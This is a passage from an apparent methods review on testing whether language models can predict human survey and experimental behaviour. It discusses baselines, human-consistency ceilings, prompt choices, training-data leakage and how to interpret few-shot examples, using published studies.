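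If the uninformed prediction has a distance of 0.30, the model 0.12 and a second human sample 0.05, then *S* = 100 × (0.30 − 0.12) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 72. The model has closed 72% of the gap between the uninformed prediction and the second human sample. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

A model's score depends heavily on the reference prediction. The same model scores 87 if the uninformed prediction is replaced with an even worse one, at a distance of 0.60, but 22 if it is replaced with a good simple forecast, at 0.14. Two scores of 72 from different studies may therefore mean quite different things.

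The grouping also matters because Na and colleagues pool some games that share a type of bonus rule but differ in their exact payoffs. They caution that a simulation can match the overall frequency of each choice while predicting the choices under the wrong payoffs, which is the same problem as in the four-resident example.

### A baseline for each stage

The simplest baseline is uniform guessing, which gives every permitted answer the same probability. A model that can't beat it has shown no ability to predict the behaviour, but even a poor predictor may beat it.

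Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, had ten models predict the results of an unpublished 2010 South Korean survey in which respondents considered 12 promotions for instant noodles, such as coupons and free gifts. Uniform guessing was off by 45 percentage points on whether people would buy any noodles, and every model did far better. However, four of the models predicted a purchase every time and were off by only 4.8 points, because about 95% of respondents said they would buy.

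Moon and colleagues also used a harder baseline, the human answers pooled across all 12 promotions. It ignores which promotion people saw, yet no model beat it on whether people would buy. For the number of packs, its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.641, compared with 1.467 for the best model. Models beat the baseline only on the choice of brand, where the best one was off by 5.5 points and the pooled answers by 18.0, so it had captured some of how promotions shift people between brands.

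The pooled answers come from the same survey that the models had to predict, so a real forecaster wouldn't have them. They are a useful comparison, but a model given no examples can predict less accurately than they do and still give the best forecast available. A fairer baseline uses only the information the model had, which differs from stage to stage.

| Stage | Baseline | What a model shows by beating it |
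|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Uniform guessing | Some knowledge of the behaviour |
| Few-shot | The average or distribution of the demonstrations | More than an ability to count the examples |
| Transfer | The no-change prediction | Some ability to predict what changed |
| Few-shot and transfer | A simple statistical model fitted to the same reference data | An advantage over ordinary statistics |

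For the few-shot baseline, Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answer to a question with the average of everyone else's answers. This baseline uses no information about the person, yet it was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales. None of the six earlier studies that had compared predictions with individuals' answers reported it.

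For transfer, the *no-change prediction* is that people in the new context will behave exactly as they did in the old one. In Beijing, average drain disinfection rose from 3.31 to 3.48, so the no-change prediction is off by 0.17. A model that predicted 3.70 would be off by 0.22, which is a small error on a five-point scale but larger than the error from assuming no change. When the target is the effect of an intervention, the no-change prediction is an effect of zero, which is hard to beat wherever most interventions do little.

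A simple statistical model, such as a regression, shows how much can be learned from the reference data. In two of their datasets, Ahn and colleagues fitted a regression to the same background records that they gave the language models. It explained 9.00% and 15.35% of the variation in how people departed from the average, about two and three times as much as the language models did (4.44% and 5.28%). However, the regression was also fitted to other people's answers to each question, which the language models did not have. In a few-shot test both would have such answers, so the comparison would be fair. In a zero-shot test there would be no answers to fit the regression to, which is a large part of the case for using a language model.

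### The human ceiling

No model can be expected to predict people perfectly, because people don't answer consistently. When predicting a distribution, a reasonable ceiling is how well a second sample of people would match the first, as in Na and colleagues' score. When predicting individuals, it is how well people match their own earlier answers when they retake the same survey.

The best-known use of such a ceiling is in Park, Zou and colleagues' *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An automated interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then put each person's full transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

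The model picked the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which is the basis for the widely quoted finding that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

Dividing by the ceiling adjusts for human inconsistency but doesn't show how well random guessing would score. Guessing would have been right 27.03% of the time, which is 0.33 after the division. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. The two-hour interview therefore added 0.14, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the interview-based model's full score of 0.85. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the participants' own consistency, that model scores about 0.77.

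A score near the human ceiling can also hide errors in the size of an effect. Park and colleagues ran five social science experiments on both the participants and their simulations. The human and simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.98, or 0.99 after division by the human ceiling. But correlation ignores scale, and in the four experiments that replicated with people, the simulated effects were always larger, by a factor of 1.3 in one case and 9 in another. A high correlation was also fairly easy to get with only five experiments, one of which had an enormous effect.

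Language models do worse against a ceiling once the average answer to each question is removed. In a dataset where 2,057 people answered some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variation in how people depart from the average is stable, and the rest is noise that no model could predict. The language model explained 5.28% of the variation, about 9% of what was possible. This 9% isn't directly comparable with the 85%, because squared correlations make weak predictions look especially weak and the dataset and prompts were different. Still, much of the gap exists because a model can score well on raw answers by predicting popular ones.

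People's consistency is not a true maximum either, because a model can exceed it. If someone wears a mask on 80% of days, at random, her behaviour on two days will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts a mask will be right 80% of the time. Its accuracy divided by her consistency is 1.18, although it uses only her most common choice.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and the abstract now gives the raw figures. Models given only demographic information were right 60.4% of the time, those given interviews 69.4%, and those given interviews and survey answers 72.8%. The participants' own consistency was 79.5%. The richer descriptions also improved predictions of personality traits, but not of choices in economic games with real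 money at stake.

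## The zero-shot stage: knowledge of people or memory of studies

A model that passes the zero-shot stage, where it sees no examples of the behaviour, may have some general knowledge of how people behave, or the study may have been in its training data. Much of the difficulty of this stage is telling these explanations apart, and the researcher's choice of prompt can make that harder.

### From the description to the answer

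Describing the situation is fairly simple, because the researcher can usually give the model the text that the human participants read. It is less obvious how to describe the participants. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, compared four types of prompt. A blank prompt contains only the experiment. A role-play prompt adds an instruction to act as a human participant, a demographic prompt adds details such as age, gender and occupation, and a backstory prompt adds a narrative about the person's life and personality.

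Researchers can't assume that a richer description gives a better prediction. Liu and colleagues ran all four designs with ten models on 12 well-known experiments, and scored how well the results agreed with 45 findings about human behaviour. The role-play instruction improved agreement on 15 findings and worsened it on 15. Demographic details raised average agreement by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Backstories barely changed the average, improving agreement on 15 findings and worsening it on 11.

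The next choice is how to get a distribution of answers from the model. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and used two methods. For *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer. Most models that people use have also gone through *instruction tuning*, further training to follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. The researchers described a group of people to these models and asked what percentage would choose each option.

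When Hu and colleagues instead read the answer probabilities of instruction-tuned models, every model they compared did much worse, and many scored far below uniform guessing. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how the researcher collects its answers. The two methods also differ in whether the model answers as a member of the group or forecasts the group's answers from outside.

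Researchers face many more choices of this kind. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, combined nine models with several settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of dividing the questions between prompts. This gave 252 configurations, any of which a researcher could defend. Cummins used them to simulate 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. The configurations differed widely in how well they ranked the participants, matched the distributions of scores, and recovered the correlation between the questionnaires. Those that did well on one measure often did poorly on another.

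In a second test, Cummins reran part of a published simulation study with 66 configurations. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the human answers

A researcher who tried all 66 configurations and reported only the best would have an impressive result, but some of it might be luck. If 252 configurations had no ability to tell 85 participants apart, the correlations between their predictions and the real scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The best of 252 independent configurations would typically reach about 0.3. Real configurations share models and wording, so luck would contribute less than this, but still something.

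Even without luck, the test would no longer be zero-shot if the researcher kept the prompt under which the model's answers best matched the human ones. The researcher would have used the human answers as reference data to choose the prompt, even though none of them appears in it.

One solution is to choose the prompt without looking at the outcome, as Aher and colleagues did when they adjusted the wording until the model reliably gave permitted answers. Another is to choose the prompt using one part of the human data and score it on the rest. That score is fair, but it applies to a method tuned to the behaviour in question. A city that plans a rule nobody has lived under has no such data to tune on, so its forecast may well be less accurate than the score suggests.

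### Three explanations of a pass

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of the December residents wear masks in lifts, and the survey finds exactly that. The model may have estimated the figure from general facts about epidemics, offices and social pressure. Its training text may have included an article that reported the figure. Or the model may have relied on a stereotype that happened to fit, such as that Beijing residents comply with official advice.

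How well the model's next prediction will do depends on which explanation is right. General knowledge should still help somewhat after the rules change. A recalled figure is useless for a survey nobody has run, and may make the prediction worse if the model repeats it under new conditions. A stereotype works for as long as people conform to it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of American pharmacists, who used to be mostly men but are now 60% women.

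Some evidence suggests that models rely on stereotypes. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who compared simulated answers about belonging to a social group with answers from members and outsiders. The simulated answers tended to resemble what outsiders expected the group to say. Liu, Diab and Fried found that models were less consistent in portraying people whose views did not fit the stereotype of their group, such as a political conservative who is open to immigration.

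Hu and colleagues also found that models predicted the answers of a general population better than those of a named group within it. The score fell by 9.9 points on a 100-point scale when the prompt specified how religious people were, but by only 1.2 points when it specified gender. These drops are probably upper limits, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups disagreed.

### Large comparisons with human experiments

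The strongest evidence for general knowledge comes from 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated participants in each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual values of 476 effects. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

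Recall probably doesn't explain most of this success. The correlation stayed high for studies that were neither published nor posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. Pooled forecasts from people were also about as accurate as GPT-4's. If people can predict these effects by thinking about how others would react, a model doesn't need the results in its training data to predict them either.

The predictions systematically overestimated the effects, which doesn't lower the correlation. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, although still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In the first archive, a model could raise its correlation by predicting which experiments had large effects. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome, so the model has to rank interventions that may differ only slightly. A government choosing between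 policies often needs such a ranking, so the lower correlations may be more relevant.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) simulated 156 experiments from leading journals, so recall is a more serious possibility. The three models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3) reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The gap was wider in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), which covers 133 findings about media and reproduced 76% of main effects but only 27% of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models.

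Cui and colleagues' models also produced significant effects in 68–83% of the cases where people had shown none, so a significant simulated result is about as likely without a human effect as with one. If half of a researcher's hypotheses were true, and the models produced significant results at the upper rates (81% where there is a human effect and 83% where there is none), only about 49% of the significant simulated results would correspond to real effects (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.83)).

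These false positives are evidence that the models weren't simply repeating published results, since a model that had memorized the papers should have reproduced the null results too. It seems more likely that the models tended to predict that an experimental treatment would work, which is a good guess for experiments in leading journals but a poor one for untested policies.

The 12 experiments that Liu and colleagues simulated provide an even clearer case of models failing to use material that was probably in their training data. They include Asch's 1946 work on how people form impressions and Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 framing experiment, in which people preferred a guaranteed outcome when the options were worded as gains and a gamble when they were worded as losses. Textbooks have described both studies for decades, but in the framing experiment the models often chose the guaranteed option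 under either wording. Across the comparisons where people showed an effect, half of the simulations showed no effect or the opposite one. Where the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

A model therefore won't necessarily pass a test just because the study was in its training text. It may be able to describe the framing effect when asked about it but not show the effect when it plays a participant. The ten models included many small or inexpensive ones, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so larger models might do better.

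### Answers that vary too little

Effects may be overestimated partly because simulated people are too alike, which is another common fault. Hullman and colleagues list six comparisons in which language models' answers had less variance than people's. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20. Each player receives that many points, plus 20 more for choosing exactly one less than the other. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, but the models nearly always chose 19 or 20.

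If a model's answers vary too little, a null result can become significant even when the model predicts both averages correctly. Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a poster raises the average mask rating by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standardised effect is 0.2. With 100 people in each group, the test statistic is 0.2 / (1 × √(2/100)) ≈ 1.4, which is not significant. If a simulation gets the same difference of 0.2 but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the standardised effect is 0.5 and the test statistic is about 3.5, which is highly significant.

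Cui and colleagues found standardised effects about two to three times as large as in the human studies, and they mention less noisy data as a possible reason for the false positives. Low variance can't fully explain overestimates in general, because Li and Ji's climate simulations also had errors in unstandardised differences.

SimBench gives some idea of where the narrow answers come from. Its score compares a model with uniform guessing:

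*S* = 100 × (1 − *TV*(model) / *TV*(uniform)).

*TV* is the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the predicted distribution match the human one. If 70% of people wear masks, uniform guessing has a distance of 0.20. A model that predicts 62% has a distance of 0.08, and its score is 60. (In practice, Hu and colleagues average the uniform distance over each dataset, because dividing by it breaks down when people's answers are themselves evenly spread.)

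They then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as human answers became more varied, and on the most divided questions the tuned models did worse than the base models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. A base model is penalised heavily for giving a low probability to something people write, so it learns to cover the whole range. Instruction tuning rewards the answers people rate most highly, so a model can do well by concentrating on one good answer.

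Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had the best overall score, at 40.8. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, so newer ones may well score higher. Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

The average also combines very different scores on individual tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on American opinion polls but only 5.5 on choices between gambles. It scored 70.7 on 15 questions about classic moral dilemmas but −38.2 on a collection of 500 moral dilemmas. The model's familiarity with the classic dilemmas could explain that last gap, since people have written a great deal about them. But the two collections may also differ in other ways, such as how much people agree about the dilemmas.

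### Why leaked studies inflate the score

A researcher usually tests a model on a few dozen studies to learn how well it would do on many others. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when this is legitimate. Their condition, *no training leakage*, concerns how the test items relate to those in the model's training text.

Suppose there are 1,000 situations in which a city might want to predict behaviour, and the training text contains the results for 10% of them. The model's average error is 2 percentage points on those situations and 10 points on the rest. A researcher tests the model on situations for which human data are easy to find. These are mostly published studies, so the training text contains the results for 80% of them.

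| | In the training text | Not in the training text | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 2 points | 10 points | – |
| Share of all 1,000 situations | 10% | 90% | 9.2 points |
| Share of the researcher's test | 80% | 20% | 3.6 points |
| Weight in the test relative to its true share | 8 | 0.22 | – |

The measured error is 3.6 points, although the true average is 9.2. The last row shows why. Situations in the training text count eight times as much in the test as they should, and they are the ones on which the model does best. In Ludwig and colleagues' notation, the weight is

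*w* = P(*T* | the researcher picked the item) / P(*T*),

where *T* is the item's status, in the training text or not. The condition holds if every weight is 1, or if the weights are unrelated to the model's errors. Drawing test items at random from a defined list of situations also makes the weights 1 on average, whatever the model has read.

Nobody has results for a new policy yet, so the relevant error is the 10 points for situations outside the training text, which is larger than either average. Only a test made up of such situations would measure it.

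Ludwig and colleagues also show that leakage happens in practice. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of the descriptions word for word. It also predicted whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives with 91.2% accuracy, which they attribute to leakage. That accuracy is much weaker evidence of leakage than the exact completions, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6% of the time.

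Instructing the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date hardly helped. GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions exactly, and in a similar test on financial headlines the number of exact completions rose from 60 to 73.

### Checks for leakage

The most convincing check is to test the model on human studies whose results first appeared after its training data end, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did for part of their archive. The model can't have memorised those results, but it may have read about older studies with nearly the same design. In that case, the test shows that the model can extend a known pattern to another example, not that it can handle an unfamiliar situation.

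The check also depends on knowing when the training data end. Companies don't disclose what closed models were trained on and may keep training them after release. Ludwig and colleagues cite work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, with no announced change to the model. They also warn that test questions sent to a closed model may end up in the training data of a later one.

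A test that is clean for one model may not be clean for the next, because once researchers publish a study, its results can enter the training text of models with later cutoffs. The experiments that were new to GPT-4 are now in a published archive, so they can't provide the same assurance about a model trained today. Researchers can keep the human results confidential, or keep using a model whose weights are public and fixed, for which any study conducted after its training cutoff remains a clean test. But that model will gradually fall behind the ones people want to use.

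If the training data are open, a researcher can search them for the study, but an exact search will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a lecturer's summary of the result. The models that imitate people best are also generally those whose training data only the developer can inspect, as Hullman and colleagues point out. On SimBench, the best score for OLMo 2, a family of models with open training data, was 19.8, less than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

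A *recall probe* tests the model directly, for example by giving it the first half of a text and asking for the rest. A word-for-word completion is strong evidence of leakage, but a failure doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data. A model can learn the main result of a study without memorising any of its sentences.

Deciding what counts as recall can also be hard. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four widely used questionnaires on personality, values and morals. The models had to produce an item's text from the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Their answers scored an average of 0.31 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the real item. A short definition of the trait that the item measures scored 0.32, so most models showed no sign of remembering the items themselves.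 GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 0.56. It also filled in the missing keyword in 79% of items, compared with an average of 39%.

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, partly because the models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. That score may reflect an understanding of English rather than memory of the questionnaire, since anyone who reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can guess that it measures extraversion. More importantly for predicting people, the audit covers the questions and how to score them, not how people answered. A model could reproduce every item without being able to predict what share of Americans call themselves reserved.

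Hu and colleagues didn't run a recall probe on SimBench, but they argue that leakage is unlikely to explain its scores. Most of the human answers are in specialised data files that are hard to read as plain text, and a model would have to aggregate individual answers to get a group's distribution. This argument is reasonable for obscure surveys but weaker for well-known polls, because news articles often report the percentages directly. They also point out that scores are far from perfect and improve steadily with model size. Neither fact rules out leakage, because partial memory would also give imperfect scores, and Han and colleagues found that larger models in a family tended to show better knowledge of the questionnaires.

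The last common check is to change the test items. Aher and colleagues wrote their own ungrammatical-looking sentences and general-knowledge questions, and replaced Milgram's experiment, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks, with a new scenario about obeying harmful orders. New wording prevents word-for-word recall, but a model can still recognise the type of experiment and give its usual result.

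A stricter version changes the meaning of an item while keeping most of its words. Cummins describes a test by Schröder and colleagues in which people adjusted their moral judgements to the new meaning, while the models gave nearly the same ratings as before. The models had apparently responded more to the familiar wording than to the situation. This test is more informative than a paraphrase, but the researcher has to collect new human answers because the old ones no longer apply.

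Of the 53 studies comparing language models with people that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one tested the models on novel scenarios, according to Hullman and colleagues. That study was the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues. Leakage could explain any success in the other 52.

### What a failure shows

A zero-shot failure shows only that one model failed with one prompt and one way of collecting answers. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had two models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at 0.07 with the actual effects, and GPT-4's at 0.89, about the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts. Someone who had tested only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that language models couldn't do the task.

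Some failures persist across models, which makes them more informative. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports results for 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management. The smallest Qwen model reproduced three of the nine and the largest reproduced seven, so size helped. But nearly all the models failed on at least one experiment, most often one about how waiting times affect what people buy. The experiments that remained difficult involved several people responding to each other, while the easier ones involved a single decision-maker.

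The human data can also be wrong. Many published effects come from small samples and turn out smaller when someone repeats the study. One of Liu and colleagues' experiments found that students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. The gap was 1.71 points for people and 0.63 for the typical simulation. But the original standardised effect was 1.31, and three later studies with people found effects between 0.44 and 1.04, so the simulation may have been closer to the truth than the comparison suggests. Simulations more often overestimated effects, and in those cases a smaller true effect would make their error larger.

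Finally, a model can fail because it lacks a local fact that general knowledge of people would not supply. For example, a model might correctly predict how much a poster changes mask wearing in a city, but put the rate 20 points too low both with and without the poster. It may lack only data on how common masks already are there, which a few dozen answers from residents would supply.

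## The few-shot stage: what examples in the prompt teach the model

Real answers in the prompt can give the model local facts that it lacks in a zero-shot test. But the model can also score well by copying them, so passing the few-shot stage may show little about whether it can predict behaviour anywhere else.

### Building the prompt

A city with 300 December answers can pick some at random and use the same set in every prompt, or look up the most relevant ones for each new resident.

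*Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction in Smart Environments* (Doctorarastoo, Flanigan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chose examples for a language model's prompt, to help it predict what someone living alone in a sensor-equipped home would do next. The program converted each past moment (the weekday, the time and the latest activities) into a list of numbers, so that similar moments had similar numbers. It then chose past moments that resembled the present one but differed from each other, since near-identical examples add little. Each example had the same layout as the test case and ended with the activity that came next and how long it lasted.

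Choosing examples for their similarity to the person being predicted changes the baseline for judging the model. If the prompt contains the ten residents most similar to a worried 34-year-old, their average is already a forecast for people like her. That average will often be more accurate for her than the average for the whole city, so the model's prediction should have to beat it.

The layout of the examples matters because *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that even correct examples can make predictions worse when their inputs are worded differently. Their order matters too, so Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, averaged over all 120 possible orders of five examples. With 300 answers there are too many orders to try, but a researcher can shuffle the answers before each run and average the results.

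### Whose answers the prompt contains

The examples can come from other people or from the person whose behaviour the model has to predict. Each choice tests a different ability and needs its own baseline.

| Answers in the prompt | Answer to predict | Simple rule to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Other residents' answers to the same question | A new resident's answer | The average of the examples |
| The same resident's answers to other questions | Her answer to a new question | Her answer to the most similar question |
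| The same resident's earlier answer to the same question | Her answer now | No change |
| A group's answers to other questions | The group's answers to a new question | The group's answers to the most similar question |

The Beijing study used other residents' answers to the same question. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) instead gave models a Baltimore resident's profile and 2025 survey answers, followed by new questions for the same resident. Such a prompt shows the resident's views on other topics, but not how common each answer to a new question is.

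A model can do well on this task by matching questions that mean nearly the same thing. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested for this with a simple rule that turns each possible answer into a sentence and picks the one closest in meaning to something the person has already said. They compared this rule with three language models on two surveys, revealing 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers.

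In a survey on automated vehicles, all three models beat the rule every time. In a survey on light electric vehicles, none of them beat it when given only 20% of the answers, or about four per person. Two beat it with 50% of the answers, but only one did with 80%. Only the first survey's data are public, so leakage into the training data may explain some of the difference. The training data may also have included more text about automated vehicles than about light electric ones.

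A "few-shot" prompt may contain no human answers. In Kumagae and Kaneko's *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), the "few-shot examples" are up to three answers that the model itself gave earlier while playing the same respondent. They help keep the simulated person consistent but provide no evidence about real people, so the test is still zero-shot.

### Four things examples can supply

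Suppose one example in the prompt describes a very worried office worker who wore a mask. The example shows the model what form the answer should take. Together with the other examples, it also shows how common mask-wearing is and whether worried residents wear masks more often. It may also point to a reason that would still apply in August, such as fear of infection.

A researcher can separate the first three by changing the answers attached to the examples. Suppose half the residents are worried, and 90% of the worried residents and 50% of the others wear masks, so 70% wear masks overall. The last column of the table gives the best (lowest) negative log-likelihood that a model could achieve on average using only the information in the examples.

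| Answers attached to the examples | What the examples show | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "Mask" or "no mask" at random, with equal chances | Format | 0.69 |
| Real answers, shuffled among the residents | Format and overall frequency | 0.61 |
| Real answers, each with the right resident | Format, frequency and the link with worry | 0.51 |

Knowing the frequency accounts for the improvement from 0.69 to 0.61, and knowing how worry relates to masks accounts for the improvement from 0.61 to 0.51. The comparison is more complicated with real models because they also have prior knowledge from training, and may predict that worried people wear masks whatever the examples show. If shuffling the answers makes no difference, the model may not have used the link between worry and masks in the examples, or it may have already learned that link in training.

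Format is often the easiest thing for a model to learn from examples. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated participants solved puzzles with the help of an AI assistant. Adding 14 human utterances to the prompt raised the similarity in style between simulated and real messages from 0.88 to 0.97. The simulation reproduced some of the patterns in people's behaviour but missed one that involved thinking aloud, so the similarity in style overstated how well it matched people.

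To test whether a model has learned more than how often each answer occurs in the examples, researchers compare its predictions with the average of the examples. This baseline can be very strong. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that gives a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The models received 11 facts, such as age, education and job, about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and predicted the employees' answers to 68 questions about work.

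All 14 models predicted individuals' answers less accurately than other respondents' answer frequencies did. The models had no examples, so they lacked the information in those frequencies. But even a regression fitted to real answers, using the same 11 facts from each profile, improved on the frequencies by only 1.0%. The facts were so weakly linked to the answers that a few-shot model could learn little from these profiles beyond how common each answer was.

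If the model lacks only knowledge of how common a behaviour is, the human answers don't need to go in the prompt. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) uses them to correct the prediction afterwards. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of a city's residents wear masks. It also predicts 50% for the 300 residents surveyed, but 70% of them do. Adding the 20-point error to the citywide prediction gives 70%.

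This correction removes the model's average error, whatever its cause, provided the survey represents the same population. It improves on the survey's own average only if the model can partly predict who wears a mask. Wei and Zhu found that predictions from ordinary statistical models made a survey's estimates of averages as precise as if it had 7–12% more respondents, and that the gains from language models were smaller.

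### Examples from the wrong person

A researcher can test whether a model has learned something about a particular person by replacing that person's records in the prompt with someone else's. If the predictions are just as good, the original records helped only by showing the format or how people in general behave.

*Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on everyday conversations. Fourteen people each wore a smartwatch that recorded their speech for 7–10 days, for a total of more than 1,000 hours. A language model then predicted the intention behind a person's next remark, such as deflecting a question. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 against a description of what the person said.

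| Information about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, only the current conversation | 0.463 |
| Transcripts of earlier conversations | 0.502 |
| Patterns extracted from those conversations | 0.597 |
| Patterns extracted from another participant's conversations | 0.460 |

The extracted patterns had a fixed form, such as "this person tends to deflect when challenged by an authority figure, but not when challenged by a peer." Giving the model another participant's patterns worked no better than giving it no history, so the gain came from information about the individual.

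The raw transcripts contained the evidence for these patterns but raised the score much less, and adding more transcripts barely helped. A model can therefore fail to use a helpful pattern in a long record. Condensing the record isn't enough either. When 40 human raters compared the methods, they ranked the extracted patterns first in 43% of comparisons, the raw history in 24%, no history in 18%, and an ordinary prose summary in 15%.

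### Do models learn from the answers?

Early work suggested that models hardly used the answers in their examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models on 26 language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0–5 percentage points for nearly all the models, and the models still did better than with no examples.

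Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered the scores of most of the models tested by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5–16 points in models that predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly conveyed the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

This finding may not apply to predicting human behaviour, because the real answers may be a model's only evidence of whether worried residents of a particular city wear masks more often.

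More recent work shows that models can learn a link between sentence types and labels from the examples alone. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) used made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and traced how three small models found the right label. As a model reads an example, it stores the type of sentence alongside the label. When it reaches the new sentence, it retrieves stored examples of the same type and copies their label.

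If a similar process operates when a model predicts people's behaviour, it would resemble finding past residents like the new one and copying their answers. This can capture a real link between traits and behaviour even if the model doesn't represent why the link exists.

Learning from the examples is harder when they contradict what the model would otherwise predict. One test swaps the labels, so that every positive sentence is labelled "negative". *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn swapped labels on tasks that depended on understanding a text. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concluded that small models could not learn swapped labels.

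The same conflict can arise with human behaviour. In Beijing, for example, people took fewer precautions under isolation even though they worried more. A model that can't set aside its expectations would predict this incorrectly even with examples of it in the prompt.

Shuffling the answers also does no harm in some newer tests. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels for models that process audio, and the models followed the required format just as well. It concluded that the models mostly used the examples to learn the format and the possible answers.

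Learning the possible answers from the examples can cause errors. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) replicated the finding that random labels do little harm, then gave all eight examples the same label. On a task with the labels "dog" and "cat", six small models given only "cat" labels correctly labelled descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. The models treated the labels in the examples as a complete list of the options.

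This could easily happen with common behaviours. If 90% of residents wear masks, eight residents picked at random will all wear masks 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The model might then give "no mask" almost no probability instead of 10%. Including every answer at least once would avoid this, but in a small set it would misrepresent the frequencies. Using more examples is safer, and so is listing the permitted answers in the instructions, although Liu's results don't show whether that would be enough. The models tested had at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones may be less affected.

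### When a few examples are really many

Suppose the city puts 300 answers in the prompt, tries 50 wordings, and keeps the one that best predicts the other 600 residents' answers. The prompt contains only 300 answers, but the city has used all 900. Perez and colleagues call this *tuned few-shot learning*, as opposed to *true few-shot learning*, in which the researcher makes every choice using only the examples provided.

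They measured the difference on a test of factual knowledge, such as people's birthplaces, with nine models and five examples per prompt. They had about 12 wordings to choose from for each type of fact. Accuracy was 5–7 percentage points higher when they chose the wording using many additional examples than when they used the five alone.

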